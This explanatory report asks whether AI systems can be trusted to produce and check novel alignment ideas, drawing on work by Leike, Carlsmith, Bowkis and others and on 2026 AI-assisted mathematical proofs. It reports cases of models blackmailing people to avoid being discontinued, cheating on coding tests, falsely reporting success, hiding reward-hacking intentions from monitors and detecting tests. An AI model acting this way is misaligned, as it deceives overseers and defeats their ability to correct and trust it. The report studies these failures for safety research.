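# Can AI-assisted alignment research be trusted on ideas with no precedent?

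## What would it mean to trust AI with alignment ideas that have no precedent?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly work as agents that write code, run experiments and operate other software for hours at a time. Developers train them rather than programming their behaviour directly, and training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted.

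For example, in tests, most of the leading models of early 2025 were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the fix in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic's staff made example data, practice scenarios and synthetic data for scoring answers, and the misbehaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

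Other work looks further ahead. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and nobody can yet run that experiment directly. In 2023 Burns and colleagues found a stand-in for it. They had a small model label questions, mistakes included, then trained a larger model on those labels and measured how far the student outdid its teacher. They called the effect weak-to-strong generalisation, and scored it by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

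PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling at 80% and a student at 75%, the score is 0.75.

Some alignment research involves no experiments, at least at first. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when the people asking can't check the report, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". They contributed a clear statement of the problem and arguments about which solutions would fail.

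### How language models acquire skill

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss. A model with a low loss has learned a great deal of what people have written, including research papers, up to its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. That data contains many examples of a field's standard methods but none of an idea that nobody has written down.

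Next, human raters compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method can teach things that raters recognise but could not write themselves, although strictly speaking it rewards the raters' approval.

The third source of skill is practice on tasks that a computer can grade, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The use of this method, called reinforcement learning, has grown a great deal in the past few years. Its characteristic fault is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in a way the designers did not intend. Leike cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to cheating on its test cases. A new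 alignment concept has no answer key to practise against, so a model's skill with it has to carry over from text, ratings, or practice on something else.

### The plan to automate the work

In March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version was an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of its more capable successors. It would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. People would also not need any fundamentally new ideas, so long as they could recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from an AI they trusted. The plan therefore allowed from the start for the new ideas to come from the AI.

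OpenAI took up a version of this idea in July 2023 with a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike explained that the team would first work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it on the rest of the problem.

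In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues for aiming at this because building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people may be able to build the MVP even if they can't build the superintelligence unaided. He grants that people may be unable to build either. The safety of an alignment MVP may still depend on humans reading and judging what it produces.

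OpenAI has set a date for something close to this. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company added that such a researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. Unlike the intern, the researcher would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own figures show that this part of the work still largely remained with people. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents did better on shorter work, and by November they were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research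 tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that the research can keep pace as AI takes over the building of AI (*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the plans for this "nebulous" and did not think that, even with AI's help, the field was a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

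*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by critics at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest sketch of how automation might unfold. In its account, each generation of agents works with human researchers to align the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the new model is to be safe to deploy. Early on, people choose the targets, and agents build test environments, monitor outputs and try to improve the scores. Later, agents come up with new research paradigms and metrics, and people review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. The paper's example of what an agent would have to invent at that stage is weak-to-strong generalisation, together with its performance gap recovered (PGR) score.

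### How people tell good alignment work from bad

Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be judged. "Number-go-up" research can be judged by a single clear measurement. Reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, is this kind of research when a benchmark measures it. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, have already done this (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*).

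In "normal science", researchers ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was informative and whether the explanation fits the other data. Baker and colleagues' 2025 study of reward hacking is an example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers penalized a model in training for bad intentions that appeared in that reasoning. The model stopped writing down the intentions but kept cheating. People can disagree about what this means, but the competing interpretations make different predictions that researchers can test. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science too, because people have reliable ways to check a proof.

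That leaves "conceptual research", on questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle by the time somebody needs the answer, so researchers have only thought and argument to work with. Work on eliciting latent knowledge began this way, as did the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of "learned optimization", the worry that training might produce a model with a different goal from the one its developers trained it towards. The category doesn't depend on how deep or original the thinking is. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's relativity, an enormous conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also leave the category over time, as some early arguments about deceptive models did once there were models capable enough to test them on.

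A related distinction, for single tasks, is between crisp and fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code that computes PGR, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. For example, they may disagree about whether a good score on an honesty test shows that a model will be honest once millions of people use it. *Benchmarking Real Work* attributes fuzziness to either an unclear goal or a clear goal that is hard to check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes another cause, specific to alignment, which is that the obvious check is sometimes unsafe. For example, nobody can responsibly give a model real power to find out whether it will misuse that power.

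A fuzzy task can be easy. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy by this definition, since nobody can write down the exact criteria, yet people do it easily. Bowkis and colleagues keep the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also point out that apparently crisp work involves a lot of fuzziness. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

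Researchers disagree about how much any of this delays automation. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite much effort, but denies that this has to block the plan. Several areas already have a measure, such as PGR for weak-to-strong generalisation, or automated auditing for current models, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike also says that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes the design of such measures as conceptual research and considers it often the hardest part of empirical work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, likewise thinks the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and judging whether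 the precise version still captures the worry. Time spent seems the wrong measure of how much these decisions matter. The formula for PGR fits on one line, but any flaw in it affects every experiment that has since tried to raise PGR.

### A working scale of novelty

"New" can describe anything from a better learning rate to a new field. The working scale below was made for this report and is not established in the literature. It runs from tuning or recombining known methods, through a new method within a known framework, to a new concept, question or measure. Ideas in the last group are what this report calls "ideas with no precedent". Most of the examples come from Carlsmith's lists, but this report chose where to place them on the scale.

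| How new | Experiment could test it at once | Only argument could judge it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning or recombining known methods | Anthropic's mix of training data against blackmail | An overall safety strategy that combines known measures |
| New method inside a known framework | Myopic training, which limits how far ahead a model's rewards reach and so reduces some reward hacking (2025) | Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge another AI's work (2018) |
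| New concept, question or measure | Weak-to-strong generalisation and PGR (2023) | Eliciting latent knowledge (2021); learned optimization (2019) |

Some of these placings are debatable. Machine-learning researchers had trained models on unreliable labels long before 2023, and one could call weak-to-strong generalisation a new use of an old technique. The new part was the question of whether we can learn anything about people teaching a superhuman model by having a small model teach a large one. Almost all ideas have some precedent, so "no precedent" has to be a matter of degree.

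The table also shows that a new idea is not necessarily hard to check. Weak-to-strong generalisation was new, but it could be tested by experiment in the same paper. Experts can also disagree about whether a safety strategy is adequate even when all its parts are familiar. Eliciting latent knowledge was new and, at first, could be assessed only by argument, and ideas like that are the hard case for automation.

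### Producing an idea and knowing whether it is right

The word "trust" covers two separate questions here: whether AI can produce a good new concept, question or measure, and whether anyone, human or machine, can tell that it is good before acting on it.

Leike's optimism relies on a claim made on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. This is why, in Leike's view, automation promises so much leverage. Puzzle solutions and proofs, for example, are often easier to check than to produce. But there are exceptions, and some came up when Leike made the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Encrypting a message, for example, is far easier than breaking the encryption. PGR looks like a mixed case. Anyone can verify the arithmetic, but it is harder to judge whether the small teacher is a fair stand-in for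 a human supervisor. Proposing that analogy was arguably less work than establishing it would be.

The two kinds of failure also have different consequences. If AI cannot produce the ideas, the research stalls and the developers know it. If it produces plausible ideas that nobody can properly check, the developers may deploy a dangerous model believing they have made it safe. The failure at issue here is one in which the system does the work as well as it can and still gets it wrong. Deliberate sabotage by a model with hidden aims is a separate danger, which Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both set aside to make the same argument.

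Still, neither question can be fully answered without answering the other. Developers improve a model at a task by training it on judgments of its attempts, so if those judgments are poor, the model may never learn the task, or may learn to please the judge instead. And Leike's 2022 proposal involved picking the best alignment idea out of a million that a model had generated, but a good idea is of no use until someone can pick it out.

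People rarely rely on the argument alone when they judge a human researcher's work. Carlsmith separates "output-focused" evaluation, which examines the work itself, from "process-focused" evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A physicist who cannot follow every step of a colleague's string theory may still accept the result because the colleague has a good record and is evidently trying to get it right. An AI system can also build up a record, but the parts that anyone can score with confidence come mostly from tasks whose answers people could check.

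## Why might AI fail on new ideas even when it is not trying to deceive?

An AI system with no hidden aims and an excellent record on checkable problems could still propose a new alignment idea that is wrong and that everyone accepts. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. There are few good examples of new conceptual work for a model to learn from.
2. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss.
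3. Alignment has no safe final test that would expose those errors in time.

The point about examples comes mostly from Carlsmith, while Bowkis and colleagues argue the points about approval and testing. A shortage of examples alone would only stall the research, but it becomes dangerous when all three premises hold.

### Few examples to learn from

Alignment is a young field. As Carlsmith points out, it offers few examples of the work people want from AI, and few experts who could give feedback on new attempts. Carlsmith's essay gives a sample of eleven works of conceptual alignment research, dated from 2014 to 2025. By comparison, a model learning to program can practise on as many problems as its developers can write tests for.

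The examples also leave out much of the research process, since a published paper contains the finished idea but usually not the false starts. Carlsmith considers training a model to imitate one outstanding researcher, "Bob", so closely that people could trust it wherever they would trust Bob. It is unclear whether this could work with the limited amount Bob has written and no access to Bob's thoughts. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so whoever picked the examples would have to decide whose opinion to follow.

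However, a model can also learn conceptual work from outside alignment research, because philosophy, mathematics and the sciences contain an enormous number of arguments, definitions and objections. The people who started the field had no alignment research to learn from. In April 2025, Carlsmith already thought leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Conceptual research might even be easier to automate than experimental research in one respect, because feedback on an argument doesn't have to wait for an experiment.

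Counting examples therefore can't settle the matter, because it depends on how far a model's skill carries over from fields where examples are plentiful. Nobody can work that out by reasoning alone. Carlsmith thinks developers will have to find a way around any serious shortage of data, but warns that such a shortage could be a more fundamental barrier than the other practical ones.

### What training on approval leaves behind

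Developers can partly make up for missing examples by having people rate the model's attempts. If the raters share a blind spot, such as an assumption that everyone in the field makes, they will rate a proposal with that flaw as highly as a sound one, or higher if it reads better. Because training follows those ratings, it won't correct the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues call this "optimisation pressure". They conclude that the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and that further training could make them even harder to spot.

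AI can fail on new ideas without having a hidden goal. Carlsmith's examples are sycophancy, reward hacking and "cluelessness", where people can't tell what to think of an output.

Asking a model the same question several times may not expose a wrong answer. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), Wentworth imagines a field in which most experts believe the same wrong answer and a few dissenters are right. A model trained to match the experts would give their wrong answer and their arguments for it, and would do so again when someone rephrased the question. Wentworth claims only that fixing this is harder than asking twice, not that it is very hard.

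Training on approval also does a lot of good, because it removes the errors that reviewers do catch. Whether the accepted research ends up better or worse depends on what replaces those errors. Take some invented numbers. A model writes 100 proposals, of which 50 are sound, 40 have flaws that reviewers notice and 10 have flaws that they miss. Reviewers accept 60 proposals, and 10 of those (17%) are wrong. Training then gets rid of every noticeable flaw:

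- If all 40 of the visibly flawed proposals become sound, reviewers accept all 100 and 10% are wrong.
- If 20 become sound and 20 keep a flaw that is now too subtle to notice, reviewers accept all 100 and 30% are wrong.

The accepted work gets worse overall if more than about one in six of the noticeable flaws becomes a hidden one. Reviewers can't tell whether this has happened, because the model's proposals all pass review either way.

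Training can certainly hide a fault without removing it, as Baker and colleagues' study of reward hacking showed. Bowkis and colleagues also cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, overselling of unfinished work, and results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. On such tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. (Both models date from the first half of 2026, and the two figures come from different companies' tests, so they don't rank the models.)

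Somebody caught the error in all of these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures don't measure how many errors get through, but they do show that a model sometimes appears to have done a task that it couldn't do. This matters for new ideas because a model may be unable to produce a new alignment concept when asked, and the person asking has no way of knowing that.

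### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Human alignment researchers also make undetected mistakes and seek approval from referees, employers and funders. The hidden errors in AI-written research make automation worse than human research only if they are more common or harder to find than the ones people make.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to find than human ones, partly because training optimises a model's output for approval more strongly than a career does a person's. They also expect AI to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and save it as "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell what the test is for and behave accordingly. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not look for it. The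 wording of a test might also reveal that it is a test, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight clues.

AI might also produce arguments that people can't follow. An alignment solution for superintelligence might use concepts unlike any that humans have, or rules of thumb learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. A reviewer would then have to either reject something that may be right or accept it on trust. Novelty matters most directly here, because a reviewer judging a variation on a known method at least knows what a good version looks like.

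The last difference is volume. An agent can write far more papers than a person, which means more errors in total even if the error rate is the same. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry. If a team has 1,000 hours for review, it can spend ten hours on each of 100 papers but only six minutes on each of 10,000. And once agents write the metrics too, a subtle flaw in one will spread just as a flaw in PGR would. (Combining many studies that share a mistake raises further problems.)

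Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks humans could eventually solve alignment unaided must also think that humans can recognise a solution, since researchers have to judge their own work and each other's. But this only shows that people can judge human work, and they can usually assess a person's good faith better than an AI's.

The argument about strange mistakes seems the weakest, because reviewers can learn to look for them. After one mistake involving a file name, someone will add file names to the checklist. An AI may also avoid some mistakes that humans keep making. The argument about optimisation pressure is harder to dismiss, since any training on reviewers' judgement will also exploit the gaps in it. Still, the comparison between AI and human research is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research "could" contain more errors than equivalent human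 research.

### Why alignment can't count on finding the error later

Whole fields have been wrong before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The belief was natural, since other known waves travelled through something, but Bowkis and colleagues cite it as a theory that experts accepted without supporting evidence. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tested for the Earth's motion through the aether and did not find the effect they expected. In 1905 Einstein's special relativity removed the need for an aether.

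Physics recovered because physicists kept trying things. Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which scientists propose several hypotheses, build on them, find that some fail, and revise. A field can make progress this way even if individual judgement remains poor. The process works best where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in psychology, where they are harder to verify. A field's overall credibility can also fall as well as rise. At any given moment, alignment research might be mostly right or mostly wrong, and people might be unable to tell which.

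Physicists could also be wrong about the aether for decades without causing serious harm. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may deploy it and only then discover the mistake.

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to everyone. This is very informative, but a harmful drug could kill people before anyone learns that it is harmful. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Most research has to compromise between the two, and some fields have better compromises available than others.

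For capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able, Griffin thinks the compromises are fairly good. It may be hard to say whether a research idea is promising, but eventually benchmark scores go up or they don't. Even a task as vague as writing a good company culture document could in principle have a measurable effect on profit. The feedback may be slow and sparse, but getting it wrong is usually survivable. (Griffin isn't claiming that it is safe to build more capable AI, only that the feedback itself isn't what makes it dangerous.)

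Alignment may lack a good compromise. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is safe by comparison, but it brings back the problem of approval. If this remains true as AI improves itself, Griffin warns, automated alignment could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle. People need to have solved it for each level of capability by the time AI reaches that level.

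Many alignment claims can be tested safely today, so this premise is easy to overstate. Anthropic's fix for blackmail, for example, came from ordinary trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test solutions on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to see. But they worry that these solutions may stop working on stronger models, which can produce more complex work and have more ways to misbehave. The premise is therefore about the step from models whose failures people can survive to models whose failures they can't. Nobody knows how big that step will be, but if it is small, evidence from the last safe model could be quite good.

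### The "slop" argument

Wentworth gives a more pessimistic version of the argument. *The Case Against AI Control Research* mainly criticizes work on keeping AI systems safe even if they are scheming. Wentworth argues that most of the danger comes from "slop" instead. The term commonly refers to poor AI-generated content, and here it means work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

In the story, a company builds AI useful enough to speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop. The team doesn't notice, because it can't test the proposal without building a superintelligence and has spent its time on present-day models, so the company goes ahead.

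Wentworth also describes ways sensible precautions fail. The team might ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to give evidence that the proposal will work. The AI responds with arguments that have subtle holes, because an argument that satisfies these particular researchers is much easier to find than a real solution. Or a researcher might invent a test to distinguish real problem-solving from slop, but the test turns out to measure something else.

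One reply is that sloppy AI is just weak AI. If its alignment ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for improving itself should have the same defect, so it could hardly build a dangerous successor. Defenders of the slop argument answer that many ideas for improving AI can be tested quickly, so developers could discard a hundred bad ones and keep the few that worked. Slop is harmful when a bad idea looks fine in the short run and the trouble appears later, which is true of some ideas for making AI more capable and of a great deal of alignment work.

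The same critics ask why slop should be worse than an honest "I don't know", since the alignment problem remains unsolved either way and the outcome is the same if companies are going to build superintelligence regardless. That seems right about companies that would go ahead anyway. But slop is much worse for a company that would stop if it had no solution, because the company will believe it has one.

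Another objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post is that an AI at least as good at alignment research as a human expert ought to know when its own work is slop, just as a writer paid by the word does. To produce slop anyway, it would have to be thinking about what the researchers will believe, and not just about alignment. Wentworth replies that a language model can be capable of good research and still not produce it. The model writes what an expert would write when given one prompt, but another prompt can make it predict what a less able person would write, without ever considering what the expert would have said. Even a model that understood the danger of slop would need some reason to avoid it, and training may not give it one.

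This answer is only partly satisfying. The part about prompts fits a model trained purely to predict text, but developers now add a lot of other training to get the expert's answer. The part about incentives is stronger because it concerns what reviewers reward. Still, the objection suggests that developers could look for prompts that get a model to identify the weak points in its own work. This would be hard if the model can't detect the flaws in a bad argument any better than the reviewers can.

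Wentworth expects AI to solve old puzzles in physics or biology, and to make surprising predictions that come true, while still producing slop in alignment. This answers a further objection, that an AI capable of those feats has obviously got beyond slop. On problems that are hard to verify, evaluators have predictable biases, so an answer that appeals to those biases can outscore a good one. Wentworth was extrapolating from AI's record at the time of that discussion, when it was already most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest.

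If that is right, even excellent results in mathematics are weak evidence about alignment research. But it also makes the slop argument hard to refute, because success on checkable problems doesn't count against it. A fair test would need problems whose answers are hard to judge when the AI gives them but become clear later. Wentworth also thought that strong AI was probably still one major breakthrough away, and that extrapolating from current models makes much less sense if the next kind works differently.

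### Carlsmith's reasons for optimism

Carlsmith accepts a good deal of this and still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His first reason is that much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. That record depends on experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof, and fields struggle without them. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Experiments on AI models are unusually easy by comparison. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat the test at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities research needs.

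Commercial pressure should also help. Reward hacking spoils code, and sycophancy could spoil a company's business strategy or its plans for better AI. Companies that want AI to design products or look for cancer treatments will have to learn to judge work that has no simple score. They will invest heavily in this whether or not they care about alignment, and some of what they learn should carry over to alignment research.

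Carlsmith finds that only partly reassuring. Researchers can retry a failed capabilities experiment, but they may not get a second chance after a mistaken safety assessment. The help might also come too late. Companies may automate AI research well before biology, and by the time they have learned to judge AI's work in other sciences, their models could be far more powerful. Or they may never learn to judge that work directly, and instead train models on tasks with clear scores until the models' general ability extends to other tasks. That might require more powerful models, with a greater risk of scheming.

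Automated experiments could help with conceptual research, even though experiments can't settle its questions. If AI could do empirical alignment research as well as the best people, Carlsmith would have it run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure which kinds of AI assistance help those people find them. This needn't be circular, because people may not need many conceptual breakthroughs to build an AI that can make them, just as they don't have to do a great deal of physics to build an AI that can do physics.

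This narrows the original argument without refuting it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP, an AI as good as top human experts at all alignment research, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require untestable ideas. He calls the human record on such questions pretty weak, pointing to persistent disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. So if all goes well, people will have better tools by the time they depend on AI's untestable ideas.

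### Does normal science depend on conceptual work too?

One objection to this plan is that normal science can't be automated separately, because it is full of conceptual work. Suppose a biologist wants to know how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. One published measurement gives about one millisecond and another about ten. Repeating the two experiments gives the same two numbers. The explanation may be that one team measured how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells and assumed this was the same as reabsorption. Seeing this takes conceptual insight, and someone who only ran more experiments might conclude that biology is messy and stop investigating.

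If that happens in biology, it probably happens in alignment. Some alignment experiments that look solid will be measuring something other than what the researchers think, and we don't know which ones. An AI without conceptual skill would miss these errors, so it would be a poor experimental scientist as well.

Carlsmith answers that needing this kind of insight doesn't turn the work into conceptual research, as long as people can test the result. It may take insight to suspect that researchers are measuring the wrong thing, but once an AI has suggested it, people can design an experiment to check. If ordinary science needs this kind of insight, companies also have another commercial reason to build AI that has it.

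If an AI says that a paper is missing a key idea and names the idea, a person can usually check, but there is no comparable check if it says that nothing is missing. A company using AI to look for a more efficient AI design has the same problem. But the company only loses some efficiency if its AI overlooks something, while a gap in the case that a powerful model is safe could be disastrous. The argument that the problem is worse for alignment therefore depends heavily on there being no safe final test.

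### What would count against each premise

Alignment does have few examples, but it is uncertain whether this stops AI from producing good new concepts. One could test this by taking a model whose knowledge cutoff falls before an important concept appeared, giving it the problem the concept was meant to solve, and seeing whether it comes up with the same idea or one as good. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests using research completed after a model's cutoff. Repeated success would be strong evidence against the premise if it came in young fields, but not if the model were only extending a well-developed method.

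The claim about approval can also be tested. Reviewers could examine human and AI papers whose errors the organisers know, once before the AI is trained on reviewers' judgements and once after. The claim would be less plausible if training reduced hidden errors as well as obvious ones, or if reviewers caught AI errors as often as human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure how good the review is, but not how often training produces such errors, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those that result from training.

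The claim about testing is only partly empirical. No experiment will make it acceptable to release a possibly misaligned superintelligence to see what happens. But how well the safe tests predict the dangerous case is a factual question, and each new generation of models provides some evidence. If researchers used tests on one generation to publicly predict how the next would behave, and were right several times in a row, including about failures nobody had seen before, the lack of a final test would matter much less. It would still matter for the first model capable of causing a disaster, because the record of predictions would come only from weaker models.

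## Can AI find correct results that nobody had before?

Mathematical results from 2026 show that a language model can do more than repeat what was in its training data. Some people claim that it can't, which is a stronger version of the point about scarce examples. Mathematics is a good test of this claim because a problem that was open when the training data ended had no accepted solution in that data, and people can check any proof the model offers.

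### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July somebody had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

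On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow allow "blowup", in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite, under a smooth outside force. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force. Earlier that month the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most random inputs. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question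 About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A company can make its AI look good by choosing which problems to announce, so a list that no company drew up is a better starting point. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The best earlier year had four, and the whole period from 1992 to 2025 had fewer than 32. djbinder attributes the recent results both to AI systems and to people working with heavy AI help.

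Among the top 300 problems in the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The share was similar in the hundreds of papers OpenAI released on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems the release covered, or 21%. They also give the number of problems attempted, which announcements often leave out. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven, and OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of those.

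### Who had which idea in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*. This predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a million.

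Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, starts by building a function that is zero at every point one wants to count. It also makes each zero count several times over, as (*x* − 2)³ has a zero of "multiplicity" three at 2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted this way, so if there are *N* points with multiplicity *m* at each:

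*N* × *m* ≤ *d*, and therefore *N* ≤ *d* ÷ *m*

More multiplicity gives a tighter limit. But finding multiplicity involves differentiating, and it isn't clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how the pair got past this. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a toy version of the problem, and found the real situation that matched it. This led the pair to try linking together "theta lifts", an existing way of carrying a highly symmetric function from one setting to another, with each link imitating a unit of multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of such moments and that near the end "Claude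 far outpaced me".

A person chose the problem, the analogy and the setting, and Claude supplied much of what made the analogy work. Another AI may have supplied part of the starting point. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a result about a "Stepanov determinant" in OpenAI's release of 6 October and ends with the finished proof 41 days later. This account is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

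In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) emphasizes the months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and thinks that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That seems fair for this proof, but other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035*, a guide to the coverage, that *Quanta Magazine* reported that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

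### New concepts, or known ones combined?

Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with symmetry (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao, 2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept in it. Tao describes the November Navier–Stokes proof as following one of the paths experts expected. That proof starts from a computed approximate solution that blows up and shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

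But the Lean and Mathlib communities, who checked the Riemann proof, say it contains new ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 results. However, Marcus was writing two days after the Riemann proof appeared, and Aaronson one to three days after the October release. Hardly anyone had understood the work by then, so neither of their verdicts should count for much yet.

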